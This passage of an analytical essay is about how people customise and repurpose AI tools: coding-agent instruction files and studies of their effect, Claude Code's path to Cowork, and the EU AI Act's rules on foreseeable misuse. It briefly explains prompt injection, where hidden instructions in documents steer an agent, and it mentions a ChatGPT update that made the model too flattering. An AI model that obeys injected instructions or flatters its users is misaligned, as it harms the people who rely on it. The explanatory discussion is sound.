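The principle of preventing unhealthy dependency conflicts with some ways of measuring appropriation. Carroll considered a technology fully appropriated once it had become part of people's routines. Suppose someone uses an agent every day, has written pages of instructions for it and would struggle to work without it. This would be a great success on a measure of adoption, but a reviewer worried about dependency might see a problem.

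Some of the principles for agents also conflict. An agent that remembers a person's goals and values, as principle 9 recommends, becomes more useful the longer they keep it, but also harder to replace, because a new agent would not have this information. The recommended warm social cues make people more willing to work with an agent, but could also encourage dependence.

Zhu and colleagues partly resolve this by focusing on the product's features. They cite Carli and colleagues (2024), who argue that designers should remove features that create dependency and aren't essential to the product. Under this approach, an agent would be faulted for flattering people to keep them talking, but not for being used heavily. This seems better than limiting use, because an accountant, for example, may have good reasons to use an agent all day.

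However, people can also come to depend on an agent because it is good at the job. Prada and colleagues (2024), whom the paper also cites, warn that making agents as capable as possible can undermine people's competence. A programmer could lose the ability to check an agent's code even if the agent never flatters anyone. Inspecting the product's features wouldn't reveal this, so an evaluator would have to find out whether the programmer can still spot the agent's mistakes, or do the work when the agent is unavailable.

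Customisation could reduce or increase this risk. Someone might tell an agent to explain each step so that they keep learning, or switch off its requests for approval. Weisz and colleagues recommend slowing users down at important decisions so that they think about the output, but the SAP interviews suggest that experienced users care more about speed. If a product lets people remove these pauses, many probably will. Counting customisations would not show whether they had learned when to trust the agent or were just tired of clicking "approve".

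## Whether customising an AI tool makes it more useful

People can customise an AI tool heavily without getting better results from it. Some researchers have asked users how useful they found a tool they could customise, and in an early study of this kind, ratings rose as people learned to customise it. Others have run an AI agent on the same tasks with and without its users' instructions, and have mostly found little or no effect on whether the agent succeeds.

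### A writing tool with editable prompts

In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) studied whether people would still value a generative AI tool after its novelty wore off, and whether they would customise it. Their tool helped scientists write the opening of a Twitter thread that explains a technical topic to the public. A good opening avoids jargon and gives an everyday example, which many researchers find hard. For the topic "language models", the tool might suggest email autocomplete. It would then develop this example into a scenario, such as rushing to ask a professor for an extension, and later into an anecdote and a draft. The process had seven steps, and GPT-4 wrote the suggestions.

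Users could see and edit the prompt behind each suggestion. In the third week, the tool also offered to add their own earlier openings to the prompt so that the model could imitate their style.

Twelve computer science researchers each wrote ten openings over three weeks, in sessions of about 20 minutes. They filled in a survey after each session and gave an interview every week. Eleven said they had come to understand the tool fully, after 4.27 sessions on average. Long and colleagues compared the ratings from before and after that point:

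| Average rating out of 7 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the tool | 5.47 | 6.32 |
| Usefulness of prompt editing | 5.07 | 5.87 |
| Usefulness of notes and bookmarks | 3.44 | 4.30 |
| The user's own performance | 5.15 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of owning the result | 4.28 | 5.21 |

Long and colleagues report that the tool's usefulness improved by 12.1%, which is the rise of 0.85 points divided by seven, the top of the scale. Compared with the starting score of 5.47, the rise is 15.5%. They attributed most of the gain to prompt editing because ratings of the seven steps themselves didn't change.

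People edited prompts to keep the suggestions relevant, steer the story or style, and skip steps. Ten of the 12 said they had settled on their own version of the process, though people edited only 89 of 720 prompts. A few edits may have helped a lot, or people may have liked having the option.

The study shows that these 12 people didn't lose interest within three weeks. It is much weaker evidence that customisation made the tool more useful. All the ratings came from the users, and nobody else judged the texts. No control group used the same tool with fixed prompts, so practice alone could explain the rise.

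The before-and-after comparison is also biased towards showing a rise. Participants decided for themselves when they had understood the tool, so the "after" sessions are the ones in which they felt competent. One participant, who worked on theoretical topics with few everyday examples, never reached that point. All ten of this person's sessions counted as "before", out of 57 in total. The average rating after the first session was 5.82, and the rise measured from there is only half a point.

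Adding people's own past texts had no significant effect on the tool's average rating, which was 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third, when the feature was available. In their final interviews, however, nine of the 12 participants spoke well of the feature, and four of them recognised their own style in the results. One of the others felt that it made the suggestions less creative. The interviews alone would have made the feature look like a clear success. It may have helped a little, since the group was small and ratings were already too high to rise much, which would have made a small benefit hard to detect.

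### How CLAUDE.md began

Programmers customise coding agents mainly through instruction files, which hold standing instructions in ordinary language. The file for Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, is called CLAUDE.md. According to *Inside Claude Code* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with the agent's creator, Boris Cherny, users were already writing notes in text files and getting the model to read them. Cherny then made this an official feature, which Carroll would call designing from appropriation. Claude Code now loads the file at the start of every session.

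Cherny's personal file has only two lines, one about merging his changes automatically and one about posting them to his team's Slack channel. The team also shares a file for the whole project and often adds to it several times a week. When Cherny sees a preventable mistake in a colleague's code, he asks Claude to add a rule against it.

AGENTS.md is a similar file that works with many agents. It began with OpenAI's Codex and then became an open format. Claude Code has also read it since September 2026.

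### What the files contain

The first surveys were small. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) covered 253 CLAUDE.md files from 242 repositories (online folders that hold a project's code and history). *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) covered 328 files from popular projects.

A much larger survey followed in October 2026. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and recently active repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of these, 26.3% had a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project had 818 words of instructions. The most common subjects of rules were:

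- code conventions and quality (74% of projects with instructions)
- building and running the software (73%)
- how the agent should work and behave (67%)

About half the projects also had a rule about checking work before declaring it finished. These figures are rough, because language models sorted the statements by subject and their sorting matched a human reviewer's less than half the time.

Many rules are preferences specific to a project. Among files with rules about commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to saved changes), 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI and 3.5% required it. General knowledge of programming isn't enough for a model to work out which rule a project uses.

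Counting files overstates how many people customise their agents. About 16% of the projects had text that matched what a coding agent produces when someone asks it to draft the file, which still counts as customisation. Other software had inserted blocks in 1.6% of projects, and those don't count. Everyone who works on a project also gets its shared file, so one person's customisation becomes the default for the others, as with the files that Athena's secretaries borrowed.

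Projects with several instruction files can give their agents conflicting instructions. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, studied 1,000 repositories to which AI agents had already contributed. They compared 386 pairs of sections, each pair covering the same subject in two files from the same project, and 16.1% of the pairs gave different guidance. In Dawarich, an app that records where its users have been, the instruction in AGENTS.md is to check the formatting of JavaScript code with Prettier, while the one in CLAUDE.md is to use Biome. Two people whose agents read different files could therefore get different results without knowing why.

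It is less clear how well people maintain these files. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects edited their instructions after creating them, while Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded change for 40.4% of files. Shanto and colleagues used a dataset of changes that AI agents submitted, so they probably missed edits people made themselves.

### Testing agents with and without the files

Three studies published in 2026 tested whether instruction files help coding agents. All used changes that a project's developers had already made. The researchers restored the code to its state before the change, gave an agent a description of the change, and compared runs with and without an instruction file.

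*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the agent took and how much text it produced. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the finished code worked, and compared files written by developers with files generated by the agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran each task three times with no file, three times with the full file, and three times with reference pages that the agent could look up.

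| Study | Agents | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 small changes in 10 repositories | Not measured | Median time down 29%, median output down 17% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | 138 tasks from projects with their own files, 300 from projects without | Not significant | Cost up about 20% |
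| Khatri | Claude Code, Codex | 17 tasks in 3 repositories | Not significant | Mostly unchanged |

In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. Generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on the other 300 tasks. All three differences could easily be due to chance. But the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, which suggests that what people put in the files matters.

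The files did affect what the agents did. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file, agents also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Many files include an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

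Khatri's results were similar. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% and 56.9%. Khatri also examined the runs that had nearly succeeded and found that the agents had mostly lacked skill rather than information about the project. In one, the agent should have renewed a login before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure, a mistake that a list of the project's conventions wouldn't have prevented.

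One line in a file, warning that a project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to help. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result came from only five tasks, and Codex didn't get faster. But an agent plausibly benefits from a fact it would otherwise learn only by wasting time, and gains little from an overview of code it can read for itself.

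These tests can't rule out a useful effect on success. Khatri calculated that a study of 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time. Gloaguen and colleagues used many more tasks, but they ran each only once per setting and tested only Python, a language that models handle well. All three studies also used models that developers have since replaced.

### Why the results on cost differ

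Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they used different agents. A file can change the result only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those tasks differ between agents. The difference in tasks is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each agent, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over cost. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success, and Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found higher costs.

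The choice of files and tasks is a more likely explanation. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and only files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They also found the clearest saving in the text the agent wrote, but the cost of a run also includes the text it reads. With a file, the median total of both rose by about 1%, although the mean fell by about 10%. The files probably saved a lot of work in a few expensive runs and made little difference in most.

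Researchers also know little about which parts of a file matter. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) criticises earlier work for testing each file as a single unit, although a file may mix build commands, style rules and descriptions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nobody had used a controlled comparison to test popular advice such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines.

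Zarzycki cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If this holds up, some of the benefit of a rules file may not depend on how well it fits the project.

### Why people may value a file that doesn't raise success rates

Developers keep writing and editing these files, so many presumably find them useful. The files could be useful even if they don't affect success in tests, because the tests check whether the code works, but not whether the agent wrote the commit message in the project's format or used the right program to tidy the code. A team that had been fixing such things by hand would save time with a file, though its agent's success rate would stay the same. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for requirements like these and leaving out what the agent can find elsewhere.

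People may also overestimate the benefit. A developer who sees the agent use uv as instructed can fairly conclude that it read the file, but can't see how the task would have gone without the file. With developers' files, Claude Code took 45 steps on average instead of 41, which few people would notice. If someone adds a rule after the agent deletes a test, and it never deletes one again, they will probably credit the rule, though the agent might rarely have deleted tests anyway.

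People may also rate a tool more highly because they have worked on it, whether or not the work improved what it produces. In the study of the writing tool, eight of the 12 users thought that being more involved gave them a stronger sense of owning the result. Dix reasonably counted this sense of ownership as a benefit in itself, but it isn't evidence of better results.

None of these studies recorded both perceived and measured benefits for the same people. Long and colleagues didn't have the writing judged independently, and the three tests of instruction files didn't include developers' opinions of the files. Researchers could check whether the two kinds of benefit differ by asking developers to predict how much their own file helps, then running each developer's agent on their usual tasks with and without it.

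### Why old instructions pile up

An unused customisation at Athena did little harm. If a programmer stopped using an alias, it just sat in a file. But a coding agent reads its whole instruction file in every session and tries to follow it, so an unneeded instruction can still change what the agent does.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled, and the median file ended up with 39. People rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the removed instructions were deleted in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file at once. Files grew faster after these rewrites than before them.

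Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction. Adding one is easy, but removing it safely requires knowing what it does. Taking it out and watching for problems isn't enough, because two instructions may prevent the same mistake, which then returns only when both are removed. To be sure, a developer would have to test every combination of instructions. A file with *n* instructions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, which is about 550 billion for 39 instructions. Someone who remembers the reason for an instruction only has to check whether that reason still applies.

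The histories fit this explanation. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it, although older instructions should be more likely to be out of date. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Some old instructions may have survived because they were good. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea, in which weak instructions disappear early, and it fitted the data worse. However, the histories alone can't show what caused the pattern.

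Chakrabarti therefore proposes writing the reason beside each instruction, in a comment that the agent doing the task never sees. In a simulation, language models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds while trying to meet hidden requirements. They ended up with about three times as many instructions as they needed without comments, but only 1% too many with them. Both versions met 44% of the requirements. In a small test on real repositories, however, using comments to prune the instruction files improved how well agents met their requirements by 17.7%.

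Few people now give reasons for their instructions. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions came with no reason. Chakrabarti looked only for the original reason behind each instruction and found it for 0.9% of them.

### When the model changes

A new model may not need instructions that people wrote for an old one. Suppose a team tells its agent to run every test after every edit because the old model often broke things. A new model that broke things less often would probably still follow the instruction and spend time on unnecessary tests. Warnings can also become outdated. Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, inserts a note into instruction files to warn models that its commands may differ from those in their training data. A model trained on the current version wouldn't need the note, at least until the next version came out.

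Cherny advises people whose CLAUDE.md has grown too long to delete it, then add instructions back one at a time, only when the model goes wrong. He expects people to need fewer instructions with each new model. This is one developer's experience with his own product, and none of these studies tested an old file with a new model. But his advice fits the finding that agents follow instructions even when doing so costs more and doesn't raise their success rate.

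Deleting everything also removes instructions that a better model would still need. No model could guess that Cherny wants his changes posted in a particular Slack channel. A team that starts again would have to rediscover its preferences by watching the agent get them wrong. If the old file had recorded reasons, the team could keep the preferences and drop only the instructions that made up for the old model's weaknesses.

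Many of the instructions that become unnecessary are workarounds, so a file may shrink after an upgrade because the tool has improved.

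## How non-coding use of Claude Code led to Cowork

People can also use a coding agent for new purposes without customising it. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 for programmers, who ran it in a terminal, a window for typing commands. Some people, including some who had never opened a terminal, soon used it for other work. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of the same agent for non-coding tasks.

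### From tomato plants to a new product

Claude Code can do more than write software because a short program can do many everyday jobs on a computer, such as renaming a thousand files. The agent writes the program, runs it and reports the result, so the user needn't read any code. In a February 2026 interview excerpt transcribed by Versolexis, Boris Cherny recalls that he asked an early prototype what music he was listening to, and it wrote code to find out.

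Cherny told Lenny's Podcast that by May 2025 one of Anthropic's data scientists had installed Claude Code to analyse data, and that the others were doing the same the following week. Outside the company, one person used it to help grow tomato plants, another to analyse their genome, and a third to recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) mentions more ordinary jobs, such as organising folders, removing duplicate files and writing spreadsheet formulas. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) adds booking theatre tickets and filing taxes.

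These examples come from two groups. Some were programmers who already had Claude Code open and tried it on something else. Anthropic emphasises this group in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), saying that developers quickly began using the tool "for almost everything else". The others weren't programmers and had to learn to use a terminal first. They are better evidence that the agent was useful, because trying it took them more effort. Felix Rieseberg, who leads Cowork's engineering, noticed them over the December 2025 holidays, when newsletters were teaching non-technical readers how to find the terminal. In an edited interview, The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*, he describes them as "crawling over glass" to use the tool.

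Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview", an early version meant to attract feedback. At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, 2026). The user chooses a folder and describes a task, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses. The agent makes a plan and works through it, reading, editing and creating files in the folder. In February Anthropic added standing instructions for all sessions or for one folder, which serve much the same purpose as CLAUDE.md.

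### Latent demand

Cherny explains Cowork's origin by a principle he calls *latent demand*, which he considers the most important in product design. A company makes a product that people can adapt to purposes it wasn't designed for, watches how they use it, and then builds something that makes those uses easier. Dix's advice to learn from appropriation is very similar.

Cherny's main precedent is Facebook Marketplace. In the interview he says that around 2016, 40% of posts in Facebook groups were about buying and selling. Nobody had designed the groups for trade. Facebook first made special groups for buying and selling, then Marketplace. He credits this account to Marketplace's founding manager, so the 40% is Cherny's recollection of a colleague's figure.

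He also says that 60% of profile views on Facebook were of people of the opposite gender who weren't the viewer's friends, and he thinks this observation led to Facebook Dating. Profile views are weaker evidence of what people want than sale posts are. Someone who posts a sofa for sale has stated what they want, but someone who looks at a stranger's profile may be checking on a new colleague or a landlord. Designers who watch for latent demand often have to guess at people's purposes.

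The principle doesn't guarantee a good product either. Jones and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tried to improve the bookmark based on people's habit of emailing themselves, with mixed results. Cherny's examples are all products that companies launched, so they can't show how often the principle fails.

Cherny applies the same idea to the model. Many developers had used language models for one fixed step in a larger program. His team instead gave the model a few general tools and let it choose which to use and in what order. This resembles Dix's "support not control", except that it gives freedom to the model as well as the user. People could use Claude Code for so much partly because its designers hadn't tied the agent to a programmer's usual sequence of steps.

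### What people do with Cowork

In July 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from 11 to 31 May, drawn from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories of work, and no human analyst read any individual session. These were the largest categories:

| Category | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
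| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

Anthropic calls the first two categories "the work around the work". They include status reports, slide decks and onboarding checklists, which are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility. The two categories make up 49.8% of the sample. Coding accounts for 8.7%, or 15.7% including DevOps (setting up and running software systems).

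The shares are informative, but they don't fully support the phrase "the work around the work", because the system sorted sessions by task and not by the user's job. For example, copywriting is a copywriter's main work, and reconciling spreadsheets may be an accountant's. Finance, marketing and human resources have no categories of their own, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is probably part of why "business process and operations" is so large. Anthropic also says that developers use Cowork for the communication around their coding, but data without job titles can't show this.

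Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so busy hours are underrepresented and the results can't show whether use is growing. It used only three weeks of data because the shares had shifted around 11 May, apparently after a change in how the system labelled sessions. Anyone who compares usage logs from different months could easily mistake a labelling change for a change in what people do.

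Most of these sessions were foreseen uses of Cowork, since the launch announcement suggested drafting reports from notes and making spreadsheets. Cowork made these uses intended, much as WhatsApp did with messages to oneself. Coding may now be the use furthest from Cowork's purpose, since Anthropic introduced Cowork as "Claude Code for the rest of your work".

A count of sessions also doesn't measure the quality of the work. At the launch, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* reported complaints about "workslop", AI-made work with so many mistakes that correcting it takes more time than using the AI saves. Anthropic replied that software engineers rely on the same underlying agent and wouldn't trust it if its work needed constant correction. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers can check code by running it, which isn't possible with a slide deck.

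In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026), a software developer, describes asking Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. It found 46 recent drafts, searched his site 44 times and recommended three. He was pleased with the answer, although one of the three had already appeared elsewhere and had never been meant for the blog. Usage logs would count this as another session and would not show the mistake.

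### Does the case show that Claude Code succeeded?

People who learned to use a terminal so that Claude Code could sort their files must have expected the effort to be worthwhile. Like the man who typed into an empty document to use onCue, they went to trouble that suggests the tool was valuable but fitted them badly.

Cowork partly tested this reading, because an easier version should attract more people if the terminal had held them back. Cherny says Cowork was popular immediately, while Claude Code took months to catch on. But by the time Cowork launched, the models had improved a great deal and Claude Code was famous, so Cowork would probably have had an easier start anyway.

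Most of what the public knows about Cowork's origin comes from Anthropic, which benefits from a story about eager users, and news reports largely repeat its account. Cowork's development was also less straightforward than the popular version, in which a team saw what people were doing and built it in ten days. In an interview for Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, Rieseberg said that the company had been making prototypes of agents for non-programmers for at least a year and a half, and that Cowork combined parts of them. The earliest prototypes would therefore predate Claude Code's release. Cherny likewise describes a long-standing plan to make models good at coding first, then at using tools, then at operating computers.

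Anthropic had foreseen a general agent, though not uses like the tomato plants. Its users probably influenced Cowork's timing and form more than whether the company would build something like it. Cherny says the team tried many options for months before someone suggested simply putting Claude Code in the desktop app.

The examples also leave out people who tried something and gave up. Cherny doesn't say whether the photos were recovered or whether the genome analysis was right, and he gives no percentage for Claude Code comparable to the one for Facebook. Suppose 1,000 people tried to recover photos with Claude Code. If 20 succeeded, a few might post about it online, and Anthropic would hear much the same stories as if 900 had.

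Other uses may be missing because people don't know they are possible. Rieseberg says he gets 50 messages a day asking for a button that would let Dispatch, a feature for reaching Claude from a phone, open files on the user's computer. Dispatch can already do this if users ask it to. The agent may therefore handle some tasks well that nobody has tried.

Willison describes Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He says it can help with anything that running code or terminal commands can achieve, which covers almost any task on a computer. Finding an unlisted use for such a tool takes much less ingenuity than musicians needed to discover scratching on a turntable, which had one purpose. A rival agent with a similar model could probably do most of the same jobs. The variety of uses is therefore good evidence of the model's abilities but weak evidence about Claude Code's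 design. If people kept returning to Claude Code for the same non-coding job when they could have used something else, that would be stronger evidence about its design.

### Reviews of 171 other apps

*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2026) provides evidence from outside Anthropic, based on 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps on Google Play. A language model identified the main topics and assigned one to each review. The researchers chose a version of this method that was right 91% of the time in their checks. They also read and coded 762 reviews themselves.

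Reviewers described using the apps for cooking, fitness, religious study, programming and life advice. One called ChatGPT "my new personal trainer and guitar teacher". AlMulla and colleagues conclude that many uses come from people's own experiments rather than developers' plans, and they advise developers to monitor how people adapt their apps. The study makes it less likely that the pattern Anthropic describes is limited to one product or only reflects how the company tells the story.

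However, reviews describe how people used an app without showing which uses its developers had planned. In the sample of reviews about uses, 59% described educational ones, such as tutoring and homework help, which the makers of an education app would have listed before release. The study is therefore better evidence that people use these apps for many things than that developers didn't foresee those uses.

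Reviews about uses averaged 4.8 stars out of five, but this doesn't show that finding a new use makes people happier with an app. People who found no use for it would have had little to write on that topic, and those whose attempts failed might have complained about accuracy instead. The reviews do include more disappointment than Cherny's anecdotes. About 18% of the reviews on the AI's performance reported problems such as wrong answers or poor memory. But like the anecdotes, the reviews leave out people who delete an app without comment.

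High ratings can also accompany harmful use. Of the sampled reviews about emotional connection, 95% were positive, and some people said that talking to the AI eased their loneliness. About 6% raised concerns, including that the AI was addictive or had drawn them away from other people. These concerns became more prominent in later years.

### What non-programmers needed

A programmer using Claude Code can usually judge whether a command is safe to approve. Rieseberg gives the example of asking a lawyer to approve the installation of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. The lawyer could click "yes" but would have no good way to judge the consequences, so asking for approval would offer little protection.

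Cowork therefore runs the agent in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside the user's own. The agent can install what it needs there without asking, but it can reach only the folders and websites that the user allows. It asks before taking significant actions. Nolan reports that Anthropic added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files.

The virtual machine can't fully protect the folder the user has opened to the agent. Anthropic warned at the launch that Claude might misinterpret an instruction and delete files. Another risk is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic's help page told people to watch for "suspicious actions" that might be signs of this. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program, since they can't be expected to recognise a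 suspicious action.

Programmers weren't always careful either. Willison admits that he often ran Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, and notes that Cowork at least confines the agent by default. Programmers and non-programmers both needed some containment, but programmers could set it up themselves.

The help page also advised against giving Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents. Yet Anthropic's launch examples included making a list of expenses, and filing taxes was one of the uses that had drawn people to Claude Code. Anyone who followed the advice strictly could not have used Cowork for some of the work it was meant to make easier.

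## When unforeseen use is a risk

Anthropic took the unlisted uses of Claude Code as a sign of demand for a new product. Product-safety law, by contrast, starts from the concern that makers test a product for the uses they have in mind, so nobody may have checked whether other uses are safe. Dix accepted this concern for safety-critical systems. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies it to AI in hiring, education, credit and several other areas.

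### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act places most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a *deployer*. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the Act's definitions, includes two that matter here:

- The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.
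- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that one could reasonably foresee.

The intended purpose depends on what the provider has written and advertised, not on what its designers planned. "Misuse" can include uses that help people, since the term doesn't imply harm or bad intentions. Many uses the designers didn't list would count as foreseeable misuse, because the provider could have expected them even without planning for them.

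The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, a turntable's performance did not improve when musicians discovered scratching, because it was not designed for that use.

The strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products. Others have a purpose on a list called Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Providers must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Three of these requirements cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use:

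- Under Article 9, providers must evaluate the risks of both and take measures against them.
- Under Article 13, their instructions must warn deployers of circumstances in which either could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Under Article 14, they must design the system so that people can oversee it and reduce the risks of both.

For example, the maker of a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs should expect some retailers to try it on applicants for management jobs. The maker has to consider what could go wrong and warn its customers, but it doesn't have to make the tool work well for that purpose.

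None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready.

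### A firm ranks job applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a furniture company receives 400 applications for warehouse jobs. It decides to paste every CV into a general chatbot and ask for a ranked list. Once the Annex III rules apply, the legal analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. **Did the chatbot's maker intend this use?** The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a broad view of intention. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes such uses. The chatbot would then itself be high-risk, its maker would have the provider's duties, and the furniture company would only be a deployer.
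2. **If the maker has clearly excluded hiring, is the company's use high-risk?** Yes, because Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.
3. **Does an exemption apply?** Some systems on the list are exempt because they do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Ranking people goes beyond this. It also normally involves *profiling*, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work, which rules out any exemption. It makes no difference that a recruiter reads the list and makes the final choice.
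4. **Who is now the provider?** The company is, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. It must assess the system against the Act's requirements, manage its risks, keep technical documentation and register it in an EU database. It also has a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants that it uses the system.
5. **What does the chatbot's maker still owe?** It is no longer the provider of that specific system. Normally it would have to help the new provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, specifies technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

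The company could therefore become responsible for a system whose code it never changed. It would also have to document how the system works, and this rule would give it no right to the maker's help. This is harsh but defensible, since the maker can't reasonably test for a use it has forbidden. In practice the company would probably have to stop, or buy a tool designed for hiring.

Much depends on the first step, which is still uncertain. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks makers may find that presumption hard to rebut. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

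The fourth step is also less certain when nobody has made a deliberate decision. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, concludes that a company becomes a provider if it builds a recruiting tool on a general system, with a prepared prompt that returns a ranked shortlist. He finds it less clear whether an employer becomes one if staff have a general assistant for all their work and some use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If such use were enough, a great many ordinary employers would become providers.

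The furniture company's policy of ranking every applicant is close to Schnurr's clear case. A recruiter who ranks applicants once, against company rules, is much further from that case. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer who calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because companies may become providers without realising it.

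The classification also depends on the exact task. The European Commission gives these examples in its draft, and a general chatbot could do most of them:

| Task | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Helping an applicant tailor their CV to a job | Not on the list |
| Putting information from CVs into a searchable database | On the list, but exempt |
| Writing a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | On the list, but exempt |
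| Deciding which qualifications a job requires | High-risk |
| Scoring applicants' answers to decide whom to interview | High-risk |

An evaluator who sorted usage logs into broad categories such as "recruitment" would group most of these tasks together. The evaluator could then see that people had used the chatbot for hiring, but not whether they had used it to judge anyone.

### When customisation changes who is responsible

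Article 25 also applies to a customer that makes a *substantial modification* to a system that is already high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR staff later use the tool to assess employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider.

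In another version, the staff only change the weight of each criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist, using settings the vendor supplied. This is ordinary customisation, but it could change who gets an interview and how the tool treats different groups. Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification.

Whether a customer who changes a tool becomes its provider depends partly on whether the vendor planned for the change. If the vendor tests a range of settings in advance, customers can customise the tool within that range without becoming providers. The Act therefore gives makers a reason to support customisation that they can predict. It gives them much less reason to follow Dix's recommendation and leave room for uses that nobody has thought of.

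### Turning to a chatbot for emotional support

The Act's high-risk rules barely cover people who use a general assistant for comfort. Emotional support isn't one of the eight areas in Annex III, and a person using a chatbot privately isn't a deployer. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people still apply.

The makers of general assistants don't seem to have planned much for requests for deeply personal advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. In a follow-up post in May, it wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for such advice, which it had seen less often a year earlier and had not made a main focus.

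The companies' own studies suggest that such conversations are a small share of the total. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, personal advice or companionship. In September 2025 an OpenAI study classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT's users were then sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% was around 340 million messages a week.

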